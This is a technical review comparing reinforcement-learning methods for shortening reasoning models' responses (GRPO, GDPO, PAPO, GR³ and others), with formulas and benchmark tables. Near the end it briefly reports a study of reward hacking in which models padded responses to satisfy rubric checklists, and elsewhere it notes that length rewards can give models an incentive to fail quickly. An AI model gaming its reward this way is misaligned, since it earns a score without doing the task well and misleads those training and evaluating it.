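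Reducing $\alpha_t$ after a fall in accuracy eases the length pressure only in mixed groups, because GRPO's normalisation cancels $\alpha_t$ in all-correct groups, where over-compression is most likely. ACOER nevertheless completed its run without collapsing. On MATH-500, average length fell from 5,553 tokens to 2,134 and accuracy from 88.8% to 88.4%, though accuracy on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. On OlympiadBench, accuracy stayed at 55.3% with 46% fewer tokens. These figures come from a single run of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and in the two runs with $\beta$ at zero, training with the same reward succeeded with one random seed and collapsed with another.

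## GDPO: normalising each reward separately

Training with GRPO normally combines a length penalty with the correctness reward and normalises the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, January 2026) introduces Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, which normalises correctness and length separately and then adds the results. The researchers argue that normalising the total loses information, because responses with quite different combinations of rewards can end up with the same advantage.

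### The three steps

GDPO first normalises each reward $k$ within the group. It then adds the resulting advantages, with a weight $w_k$ for each reward, and finally normalises the sums over the whole training batch:

$$A_i^{(k)}=\frac{r_i^{(k)}-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{group}}(r^{(k)})}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{group}}(r^{(k)})}$$

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k A_i^{(k)}$$

$$\hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\epsilon}$$

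The last step stops the advantages from growing as a developer adds more rewards. It divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it doesn't change how responses compare with one another. Without it, some of the researchers' runs failed to converge.

Their main example has two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, so each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2:

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages, before the batch step |
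|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GRPO gives the same advantages for totals of 0 and 2 as for totals of 0 and 1, because doubling the distance from the mean also doubles the standard deviation it divides by. GDPO gives the better response +0.71 for each reward that only it earns, for a total of +1.41 if it alone earns both. These figures use the sample standard deviation. The population standard deviation would give +1 and +2.

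In this example, GRPO loses the size of the difference between the two responses' total rewards. Dr. GRPO keeps it because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of ±0.5, while totals of 0 and 2 give ±1. Liu and colleagues object that this helps less in larger groups. They counted how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce as the number of responses or rewards grows. Dropping the standard deviation added only a few to GRPO's count, while GDPO produced many more.

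The paper also claims that GDPO can learn from some groups in which every total is the same, but its example doesn't support this. Three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each total is 1 and GRPO learns nothing. GDPO learns nothing either, because the normalised values are +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and +1.15 for the second, which add up to zero for each response. With two equally weighted rewards, this happens whenever all the totals in a group are the same. GDPO can separate responses with equal totals only if another response in the group has a different total, or if there are more than two rewards.

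### What happened in mathematics

Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition-level maths problems, with 16 responses per problem. A response earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Responses could exceed this target, up to a limit of 8,000 tokens in training and 32,000 in testing.

| Model | Training | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME responses over 4,000 tokens (%) | Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks (%) |
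|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | None | 29.8 | 91.5 | 51.7 |
| | GRPO | 23.1 | 10.8 | 51.8 |
| | GDPO | 29.4 | 6.5 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | None | 55.4 | 85.6 | 68.0 |
| | GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 | 68.3 |
| | GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.7 | 71.3 | 71.8 |
| | GRPO | 54.6 | 2.5 | 70.6 |
| | GDPO | 56.9 | 0.1 | 70.9 |

GDPO had fewer over-limit responses than GRPO in all 15 pairings of model and benchmark. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one. Only the 1.5B model gained much accuracy over GRPO. On the two larger models, the average gain was about half a point or less.

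In the 1.5B comparison, the GRPO run's correctness reward started to fall after about 400 steps and the longest responses in each batch got sharply longer, while the GDPO run kept improving. If the researchers tested the models as they stood after 500 steps, some of the 6.3-point gap on AIME comes from that late decline. Avoiding the decline may be a real benefit of GDPO, but the maths results don't show how often GRPO would decline this way with other random seeds.

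Every trained model scored below its untrained version on AIME. The loss was 0.4 points for the 1.5B model with GDPO, 2.3 for the 7B model and 6.8 for Qwen3-4B. Most of the untrained models' AIME responses exceeded 4,000 tokens, and the hard questions evidently needed some of that length. On the easier benchmarks, the trained models usually matched or beat the untrained ones. The paper doesn't report average token counts for these tests, so a response of 3,900 tokens looks as economical as one of 900.

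### The easier reward comes first

In both the GRPO and the GDPO runs on the 1.5B model, the length reward became nearly perfect within about 100 steps. The correctness reward fell during the same period and recovered later. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to maximise the easier reward first, whichever algorithm trains it.

A developer might expect a smaller length weight to prevent this. The researchers kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried four length weights on the 7B model. Each cell gives its accuracy on AIME and the share of responses over the limit:

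| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% |

Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 barely changed the share of over-limit responses after training. A weight of 0.25 clearly raised it, but the share stayed below 5%, compared with 85.6% before training.

GDPO avoids the cancellation of the length weight in all-correct and all-wrong groups but was almost as insensitive to the weight, so the cancellation can't be the main reason for the insensitivity. A likelier reason is that the weight changes how strongly training pushes responses towards the length limit, but not the point at which that pressure ends. A model can earn the length reward on any question by stopping sooner, even if it can't solve the question. Once every response in a group is within the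 limit, they all earn the same length reward and the pressure ends. If a weight of 1 reaches that point in 100 steps, a weight of 0.5 can easily reach it within 500.

Lowering the length weight did, however, raise GRPO's AIME accuracy at every step, from 50.2% to 53.3%. That 3.1-point gain is larger than the 2.9 points that GDPO gained over GRPO at equal weights. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so three points are about one question, but the trend suggests that part of GRPO's weakness in the main comparison came from too high a length weight.

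### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

The researchers had more success with a conditioned length reward, which is 1 only if the response is within the limit and its answer is right. A short wrong answer gets no reward, so the model can no longer get the easier reward by stopping early. This amounts to a correct-only penalty with a fixed threshold.

With this reward, the correctness score of the 7B model dipped only slightly at the start of training. The AIME results were:

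| Length weight | GRPO, conditioned reward | GDPO, conditioned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

At equal weights, GDPO reached 57.7% accuracy on AIME, compared with 53.3% for GRPO and 55.4% for the untrained model. It also cut over-limit responses from 85.6% to 12.3%. With the ordinary length reward, neither algorithm improved accuracy while reducing over-limit responses.

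The 4.4-point gap between the algorithms is the largest in the table. At the other three weights the gap is between 0.5 and 1.2 points, so GRPO with a well-chosen weight recovers most of the accuracy but produces more long responses. Averaged over all five benchmarks, GRPO with a weight of 0.5 reached 70.4% accuracy with 17.1% of responses over the limit, while GDPO with a weight of 1 reached the same accuracy with 4.9% over the limit. For each GRPO setting tested, some GDPO setting was at least as accurate and had fewer over-limit responses.

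Liu and colleagues also say that the weights behave more predictably once the length reward is conditioned, but on AIME this is true only of GRPO. Under GRPO, the over-limit share rises in fairly even steps as the weight falls. Under GDPO, it jumps from 12.3% to 31.9% when the weight falls from 1 to 0.75, and then hardly moves. A developer would therefore find it easier to control brevity with GRPO's weight.

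The two-response example suggests why GDPO benefits more from the conditioned reward. In a group where every right answer is within the limit, right answers earn both rewards and wrong answers earn neither. GDPO therefore doubles the difference between them, while GRPO's normalisation removes the doubling. In an all-correct group, where the responses differ only in length, the two methods give the same advantages at a length weight of 1. Across a batch, GDPO gives more influence to groups that contain both right and wrong answers. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

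The researchers also trained the 7B model for 400 steps on 24,000 programming problems, with one reward for the share of tests passed and a conditioned reward for length. On four benchmarks, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's, with about the same share of over-limit responses. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO's share of over-limit responses was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and its code had slightly fewer bugs.

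### Dropping the standard deviation instead

Dr. GRPO's simpler correction also keeps the difference between totals of 1 and 2, so Liu and colleagues tested whether it would be enough. The test was on tool calling, in which a model has to name the right software function and fill in its parameters. One reward, from −3 to 3, scored the correctness of the calls, and another, 0 or 1, scored the format of the response. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 100 steps and averaged five runs:

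| Training | Tool-calling accuracy (%) | Responses in the correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

Without division by the standard deviation, the model learned to make better tool calls but never learned the format. The difference in scale between the rewards may explain this, since correctness could change the total by up to 6 and format by at most 1. Ordinary GRPO has the same imbalance, but when the responses in a group are about equally correct, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies any remaining difference in format. GDPO puts both rewards on the same scale in every group. If the difference in scale is the explanation, a developer could fix much of the problem by scoring correctness from 0 to 1, and GDPO's gain here would have little to do with the number of distinct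 advantages.

The result also doesn't carry over easily to length penalties, since adding the division hurt accuracy in Arora and Zanette's experiments. Magnifying a neglected reward helps when the model has to learn a required format, but it is harmful when the reward is for an answer being two tokens shorter.

### When separate normalisation ranks responses badly

More distinct advantages are not necessarily better, since adding random noise to the rewards would also make the advantages more distinct. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that under GRPO a response's advantage depends only on the sum of its rewards, if the other responses in the group stay the same. They consider this a loss of information, but a weighted sum is supposed to treat responses with equal totals alike. If a developer disagrees with such a tie, the obvious remedy is to change the weights.

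GDPO breaks these ties according to how rare each result is in the group. After normalisation, the gap between earning and missing a yes-or-no reward is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where $q$ is the share of the group that earned it. The gap is 2 when half the group earned the reward, and 4.13 when 15 of 16 responses did.

This can put a right answer below a wrong one. Suppose eight of 16 responses are right, and all but one of the 16 stay within the limit. The long one is right. With both weights at 1, the advantages before GDPO's batch step are:

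| Response | GRPO | GDPO | GDPO, conditioned length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, within the limit (seven) | +1.13 | +1.26 | +2.13 |
| Right, over the limit (one) | −0.88 | −2.87 | +0.12 |
| Wrong, within the limit (eight) | −0.88 | −0.74 | −1.88 |

GRPO scores the long right answer and the short wrong answers equally, since each earned one of the two rewards. GDPO scores them differently, but it discourages the right answer almost four times as strongly as the wrong ones. The right answer scores lower than the wrong ones unless the length weight is less than about 0.48. GDPO also penalises each over-limit response more as such responses become rarer. That may be why it cut their rate to 0.1% or 0.2% on AIME for the two larger models, and it could also have contributed to the loss of accuracy there.

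Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) call this problem "advantage priority inversion" in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*. It occurs when the length advantage opposes the accuracy advantage and is larger after weighting. They point out that a smaller weight on length makes inversions rarer but can't rule them out, because the sizes of the two advantages vary from response to response.

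With the conditioned length reward, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one on both rewards, so no choice of weights can rank it below a wrong one. Yuan and colleagues object that such a rule throws away useful differences in length among wrong answers. It is doubtful that those differences are useful, since rewarding shorter wrong answers gives the model an incentive to fail quickly.

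Their own method, PAPO, keeps the length signal for all answers but limits it where it conflicts with accuracy. It normalises the two rewards separately, as GDPO does. If the advantages have the same sign, PAPO adds them with a weight $\alpha$ on length. If they have opposite signs, it uses

$$A_i=A_i^{\text{acc}}\left[1-\tanh\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_i^{\text{len}}|}{|A_i^{\text{acc}}|}\right)\right]$$

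The part in brackets is always between 0 and 1, so a length advantage can shrink an accuracy advantage almost to nothing but can't reverse it. PAPO then normalises the result within the group again. In the example, with $\alpha$ at 1, the long right answer gets an advantage of −0.18 and the wrong answers get −0.95. The right answer's advantage is still negative because the last step subtracts the mean, but it now ranks above the wrong ones.

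Because of that last step, $\alpha$ again cancels out in all-correct groups. GDPO avoids this by doing its final normalisation over the batch. Yuan and colleagues report that PAPO had the best results on the main objective across several subjects and models, and the best or competitive results on the secondary one.

### Small differences in length

GDPO's tests used a length reward of 0 or 1, and it could behave quite differently with a reward that counts tokens. Suppose a group has two right answers, of 1,000 and 1,002 tokens, and two wrong ones of the same lengths. Under GRPO with a small length penalty, the two-token difference hardly matters in such a mixed group. GDPO divides the lengths by their own standard deviation, which is one token, and gives the shorter answers a length advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1, just as it would if they differed by 2,000 tokens.

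GRPO has this weakness only in groups where every response is right or every response is wrong, while GDPO also has it in mixed groups. GDPO's benefit is that the length weight has the same effect in both kinds of group, although it sets the penalty per standard deviation of length rather than per token.

*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training agents, supports the worry about small differences. It proves that the noise in the update GRPO computes from one prompt has a lower limit inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. The proof concerns a single reward, but GDPO normalises each of its rewards in the same way, including any that hardly vary within the group.

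A fixed threshold avoids most of the problem, because responses of 1,000 and 1,002 tokens both earn a reward of 1. But the reward drops abruptly at the limit, so a response of 3,999 tokens earns it and one of 4,001 doesn't.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, keep GDPO's separate normalisation but use ranks instead of the standard deviation. They were training a dialogue agent for dementia care, and many responses had tied or nearly tied rewards. A single outlier could shift the mean and give all the tied responses a negative advantage. Their method spreads the ranks evenly from −1 to +1 and gives tied responses the average of their ranks.

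For a yes-or-no reward, using ranks is almost the same as subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, because the gap between earning and missing the reward is always $G/(G-1)$. If one response in a group of eight earns a reward, the other seven get −0.14 instead of −0.38. In the group of 16 above, ranks would restore the tie between the long right answer and the short wrong ones. They wouldn't help with lengths of 1,000 and 1,002 tokens, which would still have different ranks.

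### Four failed variants

Verma's practitioner's handbook gives the most negative report, describing four failed attempts to normalise rewards separately. The task was to train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward had five parts, one for accuracy and the others for behaviours such as grounding the answer in the retrieved text and avoiding redundant searches.

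| Variant | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five rewards, each normalised separately | Failed |
| G2 | Rewards for search strategy | Crashed or became unstable |
| G3 | Strategy rewards made conditional on correctness | Ran out of memory at about step 213, with no learning |
| G4 | Rewards based on the benefit of further searching | No learning by about step 250 |

None of them beat a single combined reward. Verma blames correlations between the rewards, arguing that correlated rewards pull in contradictory directions when normalised separately. That explanation is incomplete, because conflicting rewards also offset each other in an ordinary sum. The handbook's other diagnosis, that accuracy became diluted, is more convincing. Separate normalisation gives every reward the same spread, so with equal weights accuracy counts no more than each of the other four rewards, even if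 the developer had deliberately given those four small scales.

The account is weak evidence against NVIDIA's method. The "GDPO" it describes is its own method, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization. It gives no measured scores for the first two variants, and running out of memory isn't evidence about how an algorithm calculates advantages. The winning run also used a technique for keeping the model's choices varied, so the reward wasn't the only reason it did well. That run's scores are also uncertain. Its accuracy on one set of trivia questions was 66.7% on about 36 questions and 44.0% in a later test on 500.

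The competing reward already made the secondary rewards depend on correctness, and Verma concludes that developers should keep this condition. The NVIDIA experiments support this. Under GDPO, the conditioned length reward raised AIME accuracy at 7B by 4.6 points. Switching from GRPO to GDPO with the ordinary reward raised it by less. But Verma's account shows that separate normalisation can fail on a task with many unequal rewards, a case that NVIDIA's experiments, with two or three rewards, didn't test.

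### Comparisons by other researchers

Work in other fields has mostly favoured GDPO. Ye and colleagues applied it to image captioning, with rewards for accuracy, completeness and good prose, and found it did better than plain GRPO. In *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn an image into a short list of relevant facts before answering a question about it. One reward was higher for shorter lists. The GDPO version averaged 2% higher accuracy than the GRPO version.

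The results are less clear where accuracy competes with response length. In the DVAO experiments on maths, adding rewards before or after normalisation made almost no difference. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEAD*, compared GRPO and GDPO on the same two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models that NVIDIA used, with about 8,500 training problems and a maximum of 4,000 tokens per training response. They averaged the results over five maths benchmarks:

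| Training | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 9,213 | 68.2 | 6,631 |
| GRPO | 48.1 | 1,847 | 59.3 | 2,482 |
| GDPO | 45.5 | 1,643 | 59.8 | 2,171 |
| LEAD | 53.4 | 3,714 | 65.2 | 4,417 |

GDPO gave shorter responses than GRPO at both sizes, as in NVIDIA's tests. But it was 2.6 points less accurate on the 1.5B model, where NVIDIA had found its largest gain. Separate normalisation seems to shorten responses more reliably than it preserves accuracy.

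Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, also found little difference in accuracy between GRPO and GDPO. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven rewards, for properties such as valid syntax, passing the tests and running quickly. Averaged over four programming benchmarks, the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, GDPO led by 48.9% to 47.3%.

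Their alternative keeps the developer's original weights. It adds up the rewards' distances from their means, as GRPO does, but divides the sum by a number based on the correlations $\rho_{km}$ between the rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_k\big(r_i^{(k)}-\bar r^{(k)}\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_m\rho_{km}}+\epsilon}$$

Here each $r^{(k)}$ already includes its weight, and a reward that doesn't vary within the group drops out of the divisor. CorrGRPO beat both other methods at every model size and reached 51.5% on the largest model. The researchers didn't test it on response length, but it would have an advantage there. In an all-correct group only length varies, so the divisor is 1 and the penalty per token stays as the developer set it. In a mixed group the divisor is $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the accuracy and length rewards. This divisor becomes small when right answers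 are nearly always the long ones, so the updates would be largest where accuracy and brevity conflict most.

Wei and colleagues' method, LEAD, keeps GDPO's three steps but changes the weights during training. It gives more weight to a reward that still varies a lot and is far from its maximum. The length weight starts near 0.5 and falls to about 0.07 as responses approach their target, after which training concentrates on accuracy. This kind of schedule works only if normalisation doesn't cancel the weight. When Wang lowered the coefficient of a bonus under ordinary GRPO, the run collapsed as the others had.

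LEAD's changing weights explain only part of its advantage over GDPO. LEAD also uses a different length reward, which is highest at the average length of the correct answers to each question and falls for longer or shorter responses. With that reward and a fixed 4:1 weighting of accuracy over length, the 1.5B model reached 52.7%, compared with 53.4% with changing weights.

The same experiments give reason to be cautious about small gaps between methods. When Wei and colleagues set the length weight to zero, so that neither version rewarded brevity, the 1.5B model reached 50.6% in the LEAD setup and 44.6% in the GRPO setup. They attribute the difference to LEAD's normalisation over the batch and to different optimiser settings. This six-point difference is about as large as the AIME gain NVIDIA reported for GDPO on the same model.

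## GR³: multiplying the reward by a length factor

GDPO normalises accuracy and length separately before combining them. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li and colleagues, March 2026, later published at the machine-learning conference ICML) combines them before normalisation. Its method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), gives GRPO one number per response, but it multiplies the task reward by a length factor instead of adding a length term. For right-or-wrong rewards, this is a form of correct-only penalty. GR³ is new in applying it to graded rewards, such as a reward model's score for a chat response, which have no clear line between right and wrong.

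### The length factor

If $R_i$ is the task reward and $\bar L$ is the mean length of all responses in the group, right and wrong, a response earns

$$r_i=R_i\,S_i,\qquad S_i=\frac{1}{1+\alpha L_i/\bar L}$$

Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.33 for maths. A correct answer of average length then gets a reward of 1/1.33, or about 0.75, and a correct answer twice as long gets 1/1.66, or about 0.60. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length.

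Multiplicative penalties existed before GR³. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Ayoub and colleagues that multiplies the reward by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens. If $\gamma$ is 0.9999, a right answer keeps 90% of its reward after 1,000 tokens but only 37% after 10,000, so right answers to questions that need long reasoning lose most of their reward. GR³ compares each response's length with the lengths in its own group, so uniformly long answers to a hard question lose no more than answers to an easy one.

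GR³ also avoids a weakness of Arora and Zanette's penalty, which divides by the standard deviation of the lengths and so can exaggerate small differences. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, that penalty can make the rewards for correct answers of 1,000 and 1,002 tokens differ by 0.09, compared with less than 0.0004 under GR³. However, GR³ still favors shorter responses no matter how short they already are. If every response in a group halves in length, the rewards stay the same, and a response 10% shorter than average keeps the same reward advantage.

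### Adding a length term compared with multiplying by one

Two propositions in the paper compare the methods under GRPO's normalisation. In both, $\mu$ stands for a mean within the group and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the combined reward. If the reward is $R+\lambda S$, the advantage is

$$A=\frac{(R-\mu_R)+\lambda(S-\mu_S)}{\sigma}$$

The length term has the same weight for a failed response as for a perfect one, which brings back the incentive to fail quickly. If the reward is $RS$, the advantage is

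$$A=\frac{R(S-\mu_S)+\mu_S(R-\mu_R)-\operatorname{cov}(R,S)}{\sigma}$$

where cov is the covariance of the two within the group. Here $R$ multiplies the length difference. For a wrong answer that term is zero, so all wrong answers in a group get the same advantage. An all-wrong group produces no update at all.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the additive version lowered the task reward at every $\lambda$ they tried, as responses quickly became shorter. The multiplicative version kept improving. But the additive version in this comparison also rewarded short wrong answers. When $R$ is either 0 or 1,

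$$RS=R-R(1-S)$$

which subtracts a penalty from right answers only. The paper's appendix makes the same point. The propositions therefore give no reason to prefer GR³ to Arora and Zanette's penalty on maths problems. If GR³ does better there, the cause must be the shape of its length factor, the value of $\alpha$ or the groups it trains on.

### When a long right answer counts against the model

Like other correct-only penalties, GR³ can give a right answer a negative advantage. Suppose 16 responses average 4,000 tokens. One right answer has 8,000 tokens and the others have about 3,700 each. With $\alpha$ at 0.33, the advantages are:

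| Right answers | Mean reward | Shorter right answers | 8,000-token right answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 0.372 | +1.05 | +0.62 | −0.99 |
| 15 of 16 | 0.707 | +0.31 | −0.56 | −3.79 |
| 16 of 16 | 0.754 | +0.26 | −3.87 | none |

The long answer's advantage becomes negative once 13 of the 16 answers are right. Some right answers must get negative advantages, however small $\alpha$ is, only when every answer is right. Li and colleagues argue that this also happens when nearly all are right, but with 15 of 16 right, the long answer in this example keeps a positive advantage as long as $\alpha$ is below about 0.07.

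These mostly-right groups may explain why the model in *Think Twice* got worse during training. Its score on the February 2026 HMMT competition fell from 42.4% at step 50 to 24.2% at step 78, as more groups passed the point where the paper's penalty turned long right answers negative.

Li and colleagues don't try to protect every right answer. They ask only that a response with the group's highest task reward and average length should not fall below the group's mean reward $\bar r$:

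$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha}\ \ge\ \bar r$$

Early in training, the researchers measure how often groups meet this condition at different values of $\alpha$, then choose the largest value at which nearly all groups do, for example at least 99.9%. In the example, the left side is 0.752, so the condition holds with 15 right answers and narrowly fails with 16.

In an all-correct group, the reward for a response of average length is below the group's mean reward at every $\alpha$, unless all the responses have the same length. This is because the length factor falls more slowly as responses get longer, so being shorter than average raises the reward more than being longer by the same amount lowers it. Li and colleagues therefore discard these groups during training.

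GRPO's normalisation is a stronger reason to discard them. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on agents that zoom in on large images, proves that if all $N$ responses are right and one receives any extra penalty, however small, its advantage is $-\sqrt{N-1}$. In a group of 16 that is −3.87, nearly four times the size of a wrong answer's advantage in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers.

The calibration test is a weak check on $\alpha$. If every response had the average length, both sides of the condition would contain the same factor $1/(1+\alpha)$, so any $\alpha$ would pass.

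### Results in mathematics and programming

Li and colleagues trained the distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model for 1,000 steps on DeepScaleR. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% / 13,213 | 39.4% / 14,032 | 89.8% / 6,385 | 92.1% / 3,994 |
| GRPO | 57.1% / 11,079 | 44.7% / 12,540 | 90.3% / 7,256 | 92.1% / 5,006 |
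| GR³ | 60.1% / 7,923 | 46.9% / 8,582 | 93.0% / 3,090 | 94.0% / 1,764 |

GR³ was more accurate than GRPO on all four benchmarks and used 28% to 65% fewer tokens. DLER, a method that favours brevity more strongly, used only 3,272 tokens on AIME 2024 but scored 49.5%.

Plain GRPO inflated response length on MATH-500, where responses grew by a quarter with no gain in accuracy, but on AIME it made responses shorter than the starting model's. The 16,384-token cap on training responses probably explains the difference. Many of the starting model's answers to hard questions must have exceeded the cap, and an unfinished answer earns no reward. Answers to easier questions could grow a lot without reaching it.

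GR³ achieves higher accuracy than GRPO even though it adds nothing to the reward for a correct answer. To explain this, Li and colleagues suggest that a long response spreads the learning signal thinly over many unimportant tokens. That would follow if the loss were divided by response length, but the objective printed in the paper doesn't include this division.

The paper's sample responses suggest that the GR³ model may score higher simply because it finishes more often, even if its reasoning is no better. When asked which way a skater faces after spinning 2,250 degrees, the smaller model trained with GRPO found the right direction but kept rechecking it and never gave a final answer, while the GR³ model checked once and answered.

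On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the 7B model trained with GR³ scored 41.6%, compared with 42.4% for GRPO, and used 32% fewer tokens. On MultiPL-E, another programming benchmark, it scored 70.9%, compared with 71.1% for GRPO, and used 56% fewer tokens.

Li and colleagues also reran older penalties on the 1.5B model. Kimi k1.5's penalty collapsed, so they left out its scores, and they blame the collapse on its additive form. They tested the others after 800 steps:

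| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0% / 12,885 | 87.2% / 5,788 |
| Arora and Zanette, strength 0.01 | 41.4% / 9,544 | 76.0% / 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette, strength 0.2 | 41.3% / 10,412 | 60.5% / 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0% / 8,760 | 88.7% / 2,405 |

Arora and Zanette's penalty did no harm on AIME but considerable harm on the easier MATH-500. In one example, the model had to rotate $7+2i$ by 90 degrees around the origin. It wrote a single line of wrong trigonometry and answered $-2i$, when the correct answer is $-2+7i$. Li and colleagues attribute the harm to the way the penalty divides by the standard deviation of the lengths. Answers to easy questions converge on similar lengths, which makes the standard deviation small, so a few extra tokens increase the penalty sharply.

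That is plausible, but the rerun is probably an unfair test of the penalty. Li and colleagues say their experiments used standard GRPO advantages, which are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step Arora and Zanette deliberately left out. The rerun also lasted 800 steps instead of 100. A strength of only 0.01 still lowered the MATH-500 score by 11 points, as one would expect if the division was cancelling the strength coefficient in groups where every answer was correct.

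### Graded rewards

Graded rewards can lengthen responses in several ways. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its models, describes response length growing rapidly under a reward model that was given only the final answer. Most of the added length was in the reasoning, which the reward model didn't receive, so padding the final answer to get a higher score can't explain it.

Rubrics, which are checklists for grading a response, seem to encourage longer answers more directly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer responses satisfied more of the items that required something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with satisfying items that required something to be absent. This is a correlation, though adding material could plausibly help a response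 satisfy more items of the first kind.

Developers can sometimes fix the reward itself. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) added a score for whether each part of a response was necessary and factually correct. Responses got shorter while covering about as much of the rubric, and their win rate against the untrained model on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues work on the reward model's length bias instead, and object that some earlier corrections never established what form that bias takes.

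A developer who keeps the original reward can't apply the length penalty only to right answers, because chat responses aren't marked right or wrong. Li and colleagues tried penalising length only in responses that scored above a threshold. Every threshold they tested gave a lower task reward than plain GRPO and made responses shorter than the starting model's. GR³ needs no threshold because its length pressure rises gradually with $R$.

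They tested it on Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off, using chat prompts and a learned reward model. Each cell gives the score and average tokens:

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 / 1,139 | 40.1 / 737 |
| | GRPO | 85.8 / 2,374 | 33.9 / 1,993 |
| | GR³ | 85.9 / 1,377 | 44.1 / 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 / 1,171 | 50.2 / 778 |
| | GRPO | 90.6 / 2,343 | 53.5 / 1,670 |
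| | GR³ | 92.8 / 1,178 | 55.8 / 765 |

GRPO doubled the length of the 8B model's responses on Arena-Hard-Auto, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. GR³ kept them at 1,178 and scored slightly higher. GRPO also lowered the 4B model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score below where it was before training. These results are the best evidence for GR³, because much of the extra length was clearly useless and GR³ avoided nearly all of it.

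The method depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't affect plain GRPO, but under GR³ it gives $(R+1)S=RS+S$, which brings back an additive bonus for brevity, even for the worst response. With negative rewards, GR³ would favour longer responses. Li and colleagues avoid that by passing the difference between each response's score and a reference response's score through a sigmoid, so every reward lies between 0 and 1.

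GR³ also needed a much smaller $\alpha$ for chat, 0.00133 instead of 0.33. Graded rewards are often close together, so a moderate length factor can easily change their order. With an $\alpha$ of 0.3, a response with a reward of 0.60 and 1.2 times the average length ends up with 0.441, while one with a reward of 0.55 and 0.8 times the average length ends up with 0.444. The shorter response then ranks higher despite its lower original reward.

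It is surprising that such a small $\alpha$ had any effect, since doubling a response's length from the average lowers its reward by only 0.13%. The sigmoid may be the reason, because its curve is almost flat once a response easily beats the reference. A lead of six points gives 0.9975 and a lead of seven gives 0.9991, a difference about as small as the length penalty. This explanation would also fit the training curves, in which GR³ responses grew at first and shrank after quality had levelled off.

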